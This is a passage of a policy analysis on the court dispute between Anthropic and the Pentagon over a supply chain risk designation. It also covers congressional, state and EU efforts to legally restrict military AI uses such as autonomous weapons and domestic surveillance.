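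The D.C. Circuit's ruling effectively sets the rule for the whole country, because only that court can review exclusions under section 4713. Other courts would normally be free to disagree with a regional appeals court. The full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court could reverse the decision, and Congress could rewrite the definition.

Contractors may also react more strongly than the ruling requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). The exclusion covers work for the Pentagon, but a contractor with both military and commercial customers may find it simpler to drop Claude than to separate the two kinds of work.

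### Critics and defenders of the ruling

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA is not neutral, since it had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. But it represents an industry that includes Anthropic's competitors, which might have been expected to welcome the exclusion. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. The groups that backed Anthropic included retired military officers, former judges and Catholic theologians.

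In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published on Lawfare, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling and argued that Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind. A neutral dictionary definition of "manipulate" does not show that Congress intended that meaning in a list that starts with sabotage.

The one brief for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), his response to Lin's judgment in August, agreed with her that officials cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security. But Thayer thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". After the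 September ruling, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, similarly argued that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

Lin had already agreed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The government's best reason for going further was that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin was unconvinced because Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem and existing rules already appeared to deal with risky subcontractors.

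### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their ruling, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court decisions, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's judgment. It warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Pentagon declined to comment.

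Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks one is likely here (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and they do not show how often the court let such rulings stand.

The case was still open in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December. There is no public sign that the government has appealed Lin's August judgment. Its earlier appeal, against her temporary March order, had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with most of the other agencies it sued and with military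 contractors' commercial operations.

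## 2025 to December 2026: attempts to put limits on AI use into law

If Congress banned a use of AI, every Pentagon contract with an "all lawful uses" clause would exclude that use, whether or not the supplier had asked for a limit. The ban would also cover models that the Pentagon built itself or downloaded for free. Anthropic could then sign the clause it refused in February 2026 without giving up any limit that Congress had put into law, though so far Congress has enacted very little of what Anthropic wanted.

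### Present law on autonomous weapons

No federal statute bans weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy last updated in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, give the example of a weapon that operates autonomously once someone has assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy it.

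Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon twice, before formal development and again before its use in operations. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". Under section 1061 of the 2026 defense act, the Pentagon must tell Congress's defense committees about a waiver within 30 days of issuing it. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified, though officials can add a classified annex.

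Congress therefore learns of a waiver after the decision, possibly when the weapon is already in use. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require another notice when a waiver lasts longer than originally estimated.

The directive also lasts only as long as the Pentagon keeps it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update it within 90 days and to review it every year. Because the directive is an internal policy, a use that violates it may still be lawful, so an "all lawful uses" clause might not exclude that use. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version by date in an attempt to avoid both problems.

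### Present law on buying Americans' data

Agencies argue that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches do not apply to data they buy. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered location data bought from commercial brokers. The Stored Communications Act also leaves such purchases possible, because a broker may have bought its data from a company the Act does not cover, such as the maker of a weather app.

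Some rules apply to purchased data. Pentagon intelligence agencies need an authorized purpose to collect information about Americans, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for law enforcement. But the Pentagon's intelligence manual counts anything the public can buy as publicly available. None of these rules plainly forbids an agency from combining purchased records about millions of people.

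In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei was therefore largely right about the gap in the law, and an "all lawful uses" clause extends that gap to every AI model the Pentagon buys.

### What the Senate committee proposed on weapons

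The National Defense Authorization Act is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included limits on both disputed uses in its draft of the 2027 act. Bloomberg Law linked this step to the Anthropic dispute (*Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). The language largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

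The limits are in section 1647, in the text reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Unless another statute allowed it, the defense secretary could not use AI:

- to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon;
- to apply lethal force with an autonomous weapon "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment";
- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, subject to large exceptions.

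The nuclear ban is clear but covers only the decision to launch. Liang notes that a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also have banned the use of AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left out the targeting ban.

The ban on autonomous killing depends on what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Section 1647 defines these levels by the risk a weapon poses to human life if it fails. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. The levels determine how thoroughly the Pentagon must test a weapon, but they do not specify how much a human has to decide.

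Other parts of the section are more concrete. As far as practicable, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records that let investigators check an attack afterwards. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses in a central repository. Testers would have to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This addresses Amodei's main objection, that current models are too unreliable to control weapons. But according to Liang, the office that would do the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

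Section 1647 exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target objects and not people. This would allow much of the missile and drone defense that Emil Michael had worried about.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes the section as writing the Pentagon's existing review process into law. This would strengthen the process, because Hegseth could no longer abolish it with a memorandum. But the section would also change who does the reviewing. The directive spreads the approvals among several senior officials, while Section 1647 would give both reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering or someone the defense secretary chose, who would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary is Michael, who wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic a risk.

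The draft does not mention the directive's waiver. Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

### The surveillance clause and its exceptions

The bill's ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States is much narrower than Bloomberg Law reported. It covers only activity "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution", and it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The government considers it lawful to buy and analyze location data, so the clause would probably let it continue doing so.

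The ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used". That phrase could help people who object, because a court might decide that buying records does not excuse an otherwise unconstitutional analysis. But the court would first have to find the analysis unconstitutional, and that question is unsettled.

A bigger problem is that a later subsection limits "the requirements of this section" to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. On a literal reading, the surveillance ban would not apply to an ordinary surveillance system. A judge might reject that reading because it makes the ban nearly pointless, or might decide that a prohibition is not a "requirement". A developer should not have to rely on either argument, and Congress could fix the problem with one sentence.

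Other bills are stronger on surveillance:

- The AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. An agency could not meet that test by buying everyone's records and looking for patterns. Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the Pentagon would have to notify Congress of waivers within five days.
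- Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) lists "homeland-facing surveillance or monitoring" among the high-consequence uses of AI, alongside nuclear command and lethal targeting.
- An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) refers to domestic surveillance that would "implicate the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law". This wording leaves the same gap as section 1647 if buying data does not implicate either.

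Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would make the Pentagon name accountable individuals for each AI system that recommends or attacks targets. The committee took much of its language on human responsibility from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), thought Congress was responding to fears that autonomous weapons would kill civilians with no "clear human decision-maker in the chain".

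### Retaliation, enforcement and the state of the bill

Section 1647 protects military operators so that they can report problems with a weapon "without fear of reprisal", but it does not protect suppliers that the Pentagon punishes for refusing a contract term. To protect them, Congress would have to amend the procurement statutes that Hegseth used, for example by stating that an openly declared restriction on use is not a supply chain risk.

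The bill might also make such disputes less likely by giving the Pentagon more suppliers. Section 1646 would have it add more models to GenAI.mil, its platform for staff, with particular attention to small companies. Trump's June memorandum also called for quickly bringing in the best models from several vendors. With many suppliers, the Pentagon has less reason to fear a refusal in the middle of a fight. But it can also replace a supplier more easily, so each company has less power to insist on its own terms.

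Nobody outside the government could easily enforce section 1647. It provides no penalty or right to sue, and relies on annual reports to Congress until 2037. The text also describes the section as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures, but sets no end date or test of maturity, so a future defense secretary could argue that the technology had matured.

The House bill is weaker still. It would tell the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force, but would leave most of the details to the department. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing it with the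 Senate committee's draft rather than a version passed by the full Senate.

The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was still deciding what to put in the final bill, so none of these limits is law yet. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, had urged negotiators to include strong limits. If Congress adjourns without passing the bill, it dies, and the next Congress, under Democratic control, will have to start again in January. The new bill might contain a stronger surveillance clause, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

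### AI safety laws in California, New York and Europe

Several governments already have laws that regulate AI developers. If one of these laws required a developer to keep certain safeguards, the developer could cite that law when an agency asked it to remove them. The existing laws give developers very little protection of this kind.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

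SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Mass surveillance would not normally cause harm of either kind. An autonomous weapon could, but the definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. As written, it would therefore not interfere in a dispute like Anthropic's. It would mainly help through publicity, since a developer that weakened its published safeguards to please an agency might have to explain the change.

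New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers large developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have cited that duty to any customer, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill after legislators accepted changes that brought it close to California's law. The final version drops the ban on release and requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

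Even a much tougher state law could not solve the problem, because the Constitution does not let states regulate the federal government's own operations. A state can impose duties on a company that sells to the Pentagon, but federal law overrides any that conflict with it. Congress could also cancel state AI laws more broadly. Legislators dropped an attempt to do so shortly before they passed last year's defense bill, and Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the 2027 bill could include another. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone cannot repeal them.

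The European Union's AI Act goes further, binding both the companies that sell AI systems in the EU and the public bodies that use them. It bans some practices, such as building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If a European police force asked a company for such a database, both would break the law by going ahead, so the company would have a strong reason to refuse.

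The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company operates them. It would apply if an army later gave the same system to the police for ordinary investigations. Congress cannot preempt European law, but the Act would not help Anthropic with the Pentagon, which is a military customer outside the EU.

### Government power to stop a model

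Developers that want binding rules also have to consider how officials would use the power behind them. On 12 June 2026, two days after the Senate committee finished its draft, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the combined result as licensing in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing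 to release information about the framework.

Giving the government some early access to models is easy to defend, because a model that can break into computer networks may endanger people long before a court could hear a case about it. But a company asked to join a voluntary scheme will take the request more seriously after officials have forced a competitor to withdraw its products. Export licenses put similar pressure on encryption companies in the 1990s.

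Secrecy makes the arrangement worse for developers because, if they do not know what standard a model has to meet, they cannot show that officials applied it unfairly or that a delay was really about contract terms. There is no public evidence that Commerce acted against Anthropic in June because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but the two disputes overlapped, and a published standard would make it easier to rule out a connection.

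In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed giving the government more power over developers. He wants legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Officials could block a training run they considered too risky, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

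This is compatible with his refusal in February, because blocking a dangerous model prevents a use, whereas the Pentagon wanted to force one. But if the same officials can hold up a developer's next model, they could offer to let it through in return for the developer dropping a limit on surveillance, and they would not need to put the offer in writing.

A blocking power would be safer for developers if Congress gave it to a body that does not buy AI, listed the risks that body may consider, and required written reasons that a court could review quickly. Congress could also forbid the body from considering whether a company had refused to sell to the government. CALEA is a partial precedent because it requires a court to make certain findings before it can penalize a carrier.

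### One limit written four ways

Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for 10 million phones in the United States. It wants an AI model to identify everyone who attended a protest and work out whom they met. A developer wants to prevent this, and "no mass surveillance of Americans" could take any of these forms:

- *A usage policy.* "Customers may not use our models for mass surveillance of Americans."
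- *A contract term.* "The agency will not use the model to analyze bulk records about Americans, including records it has bought."
- *A duty on the company.* "No company may supply AI for the analysis of bulk records about Americans unless the agency first provides a court order. Anyone whose records the agency analyzes unlawfully may recover $1,000 from the supplier."
- *A limit on the agency.* "No agency may use AI to analyze bulk records about Americans, however it obtained them, without a court order."

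The last two are hypothetical statutes. Each form holds up differently under pressure:

| Pressure | Usage policy | Contract term | Duty on the company | Limit on the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing power | The agency chooses another supplier | The agency refuses to sign, or leaves when the contract ends | Other suppliers must refuse too, but the agency can run a free model itself | Changing models does not help |
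| Supply chain designation | Officials can call the policy a risk | Officials can call attempts to enforce the term a risk | The company can show that the law required its refusal | The company does not have to refuse anything lawful |
| Compulsory order | May override the policy | May override the term | Conflicts with the duty, so a court must decide which law prevails | Cannot authorize what the statute forbids, unless another law clearly does |
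| Secret reinterpretation | The company may never see the use | Agency lawyers can read "bulk" narrowly without telling the company | The company's lawyers must also be satisfied | Agency lawyers can decide alone |
| Repeal | The company can drop the policy itself | The two sides can amend the term | Takes an act of Congress | Takes an act of Congress |

The limit on the agency withstands most kinds of pressure best, because it does not depend on any company's courage or market share. Its weakness is that the government can secretly reinterpret it, as President Roosevelt did with the wiretap ban in 1940 and John Yoo did with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act after 2001. In this example, agency lawyers might decide that records without names are not "about Americans", even though it is easy to identify the owner of a phone that is at the same address every night.

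The duty on the company makes this harder, because a second set of lawyers has to agree and their client would pay for a mistake. If the agency analyzed all 10 million people unlawfully, the supplier could owe:

10,000,000 people × $1,000 = $10 billion

A figure like that would make a general counsel ask for the court order. But the incentive would work only if the people affected found out, and Congress could still remove it by granting immunity afterwards, as it did for phone companies in 2008.

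The duty would have to concern something the company can see. Anthropic cannot read prompts on military systems, so a rule against "knowingly" assisting mass surveillance would rarely apply to it. The version above requires the agency to produce a court order before it gets the model for this purpose. An agency could still buy the model for general office work and then misuse it. Closing that loophole would require records of how the agency uses the model, which a judge or inspector could examine.

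A contract term is much weaker than either statute, but it would still be useful alongside a limit on the agency. A supplier that discovered a violation could end the contract, as OpenAI says it can, without persuading a prosecutor to act against the government.

### Who should decide

The best argument for a statute is that both sides of the Anthropic dispute said Congress should decide. A clear law would answer both Michael's complaint that a company was making policy and Amodei's that the law was outdated. Officials who wanted to change it would have to make their case in public, and no company would have to choose between its limits on AI use and its contracts.

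A statute would also protect people whom no company had protected. Anthropic's surveillance limit covers Americans, while the Senate's clause covers anyone in the United States, including foreigners, but not Americans abroad. Neither is better for everyone, but voters can complain to their senators about the clause, whereas Anthropic can change its own limit whenever it likes.

Defense officials have good reasons to want freedom of action. Congress legislates slowly, and a rule based on the failures of today's models could ban a weapon that later turns out to be more accurate than a human operator. An enemy may not observe the same limits. Some lawyers would add that the president, as commander in chief, must be able to direct a battle without asking Congress which software to use. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, so this argument is stronger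 against a law that dictated tactics than against one that banned a category of weapon or domestic surveillance.

Dependence on suppliers is a separate worry, and it extends beyond Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a provision that appeared to rebuff companies, including SpaceX, that wanted to own a missile-defense system and license it to the Pentagon. Critics feared that such contractors could shut the system off for arbitrary reasons. A legal limit on the Pentagon does not create this danger, because it gives no supplier the power to shut a system off. Officials who object to a vendor's veto should therefore find a statute easier to accept than a contract term.

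To reduce the risk of outdated rules, Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting the Pentagon depart from parts of the policy when warranted and making a detailed law expire after one or two years. An end date would force Congress to reconsider the evidence, but it would also give opponents regular chances to let the limit lapse without voting against it. The tradeoff seems reasonable for weapons, whose reliability may improve quickly. It makes less sense for surveillance, because better AI makes the analysis of purchased records more intrusive.

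The remaining objection is that companies may ask for rules that suit themselves. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic would benefit commercially from a ban on the two uses it already refuses, because its competitors could no longer win contracts by allowing them. In 1994 the phone companies wanted CALEA to cover their competitors for much the same reason. Large developers can also afford outside tests and resident evaluators more easily than new companies can.

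A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check whom the rule would burden, though that interest does not make the rule wrong. The surveillance ban in the AI Guardrails Act would restrict an agency and give Anthropic no special status. A waiting period before training, however, could protect whichever company was ahead when it began. Legislators could reduce that risk by taking evidence from smaller developers and people outside the industry before setting the length of the wait.
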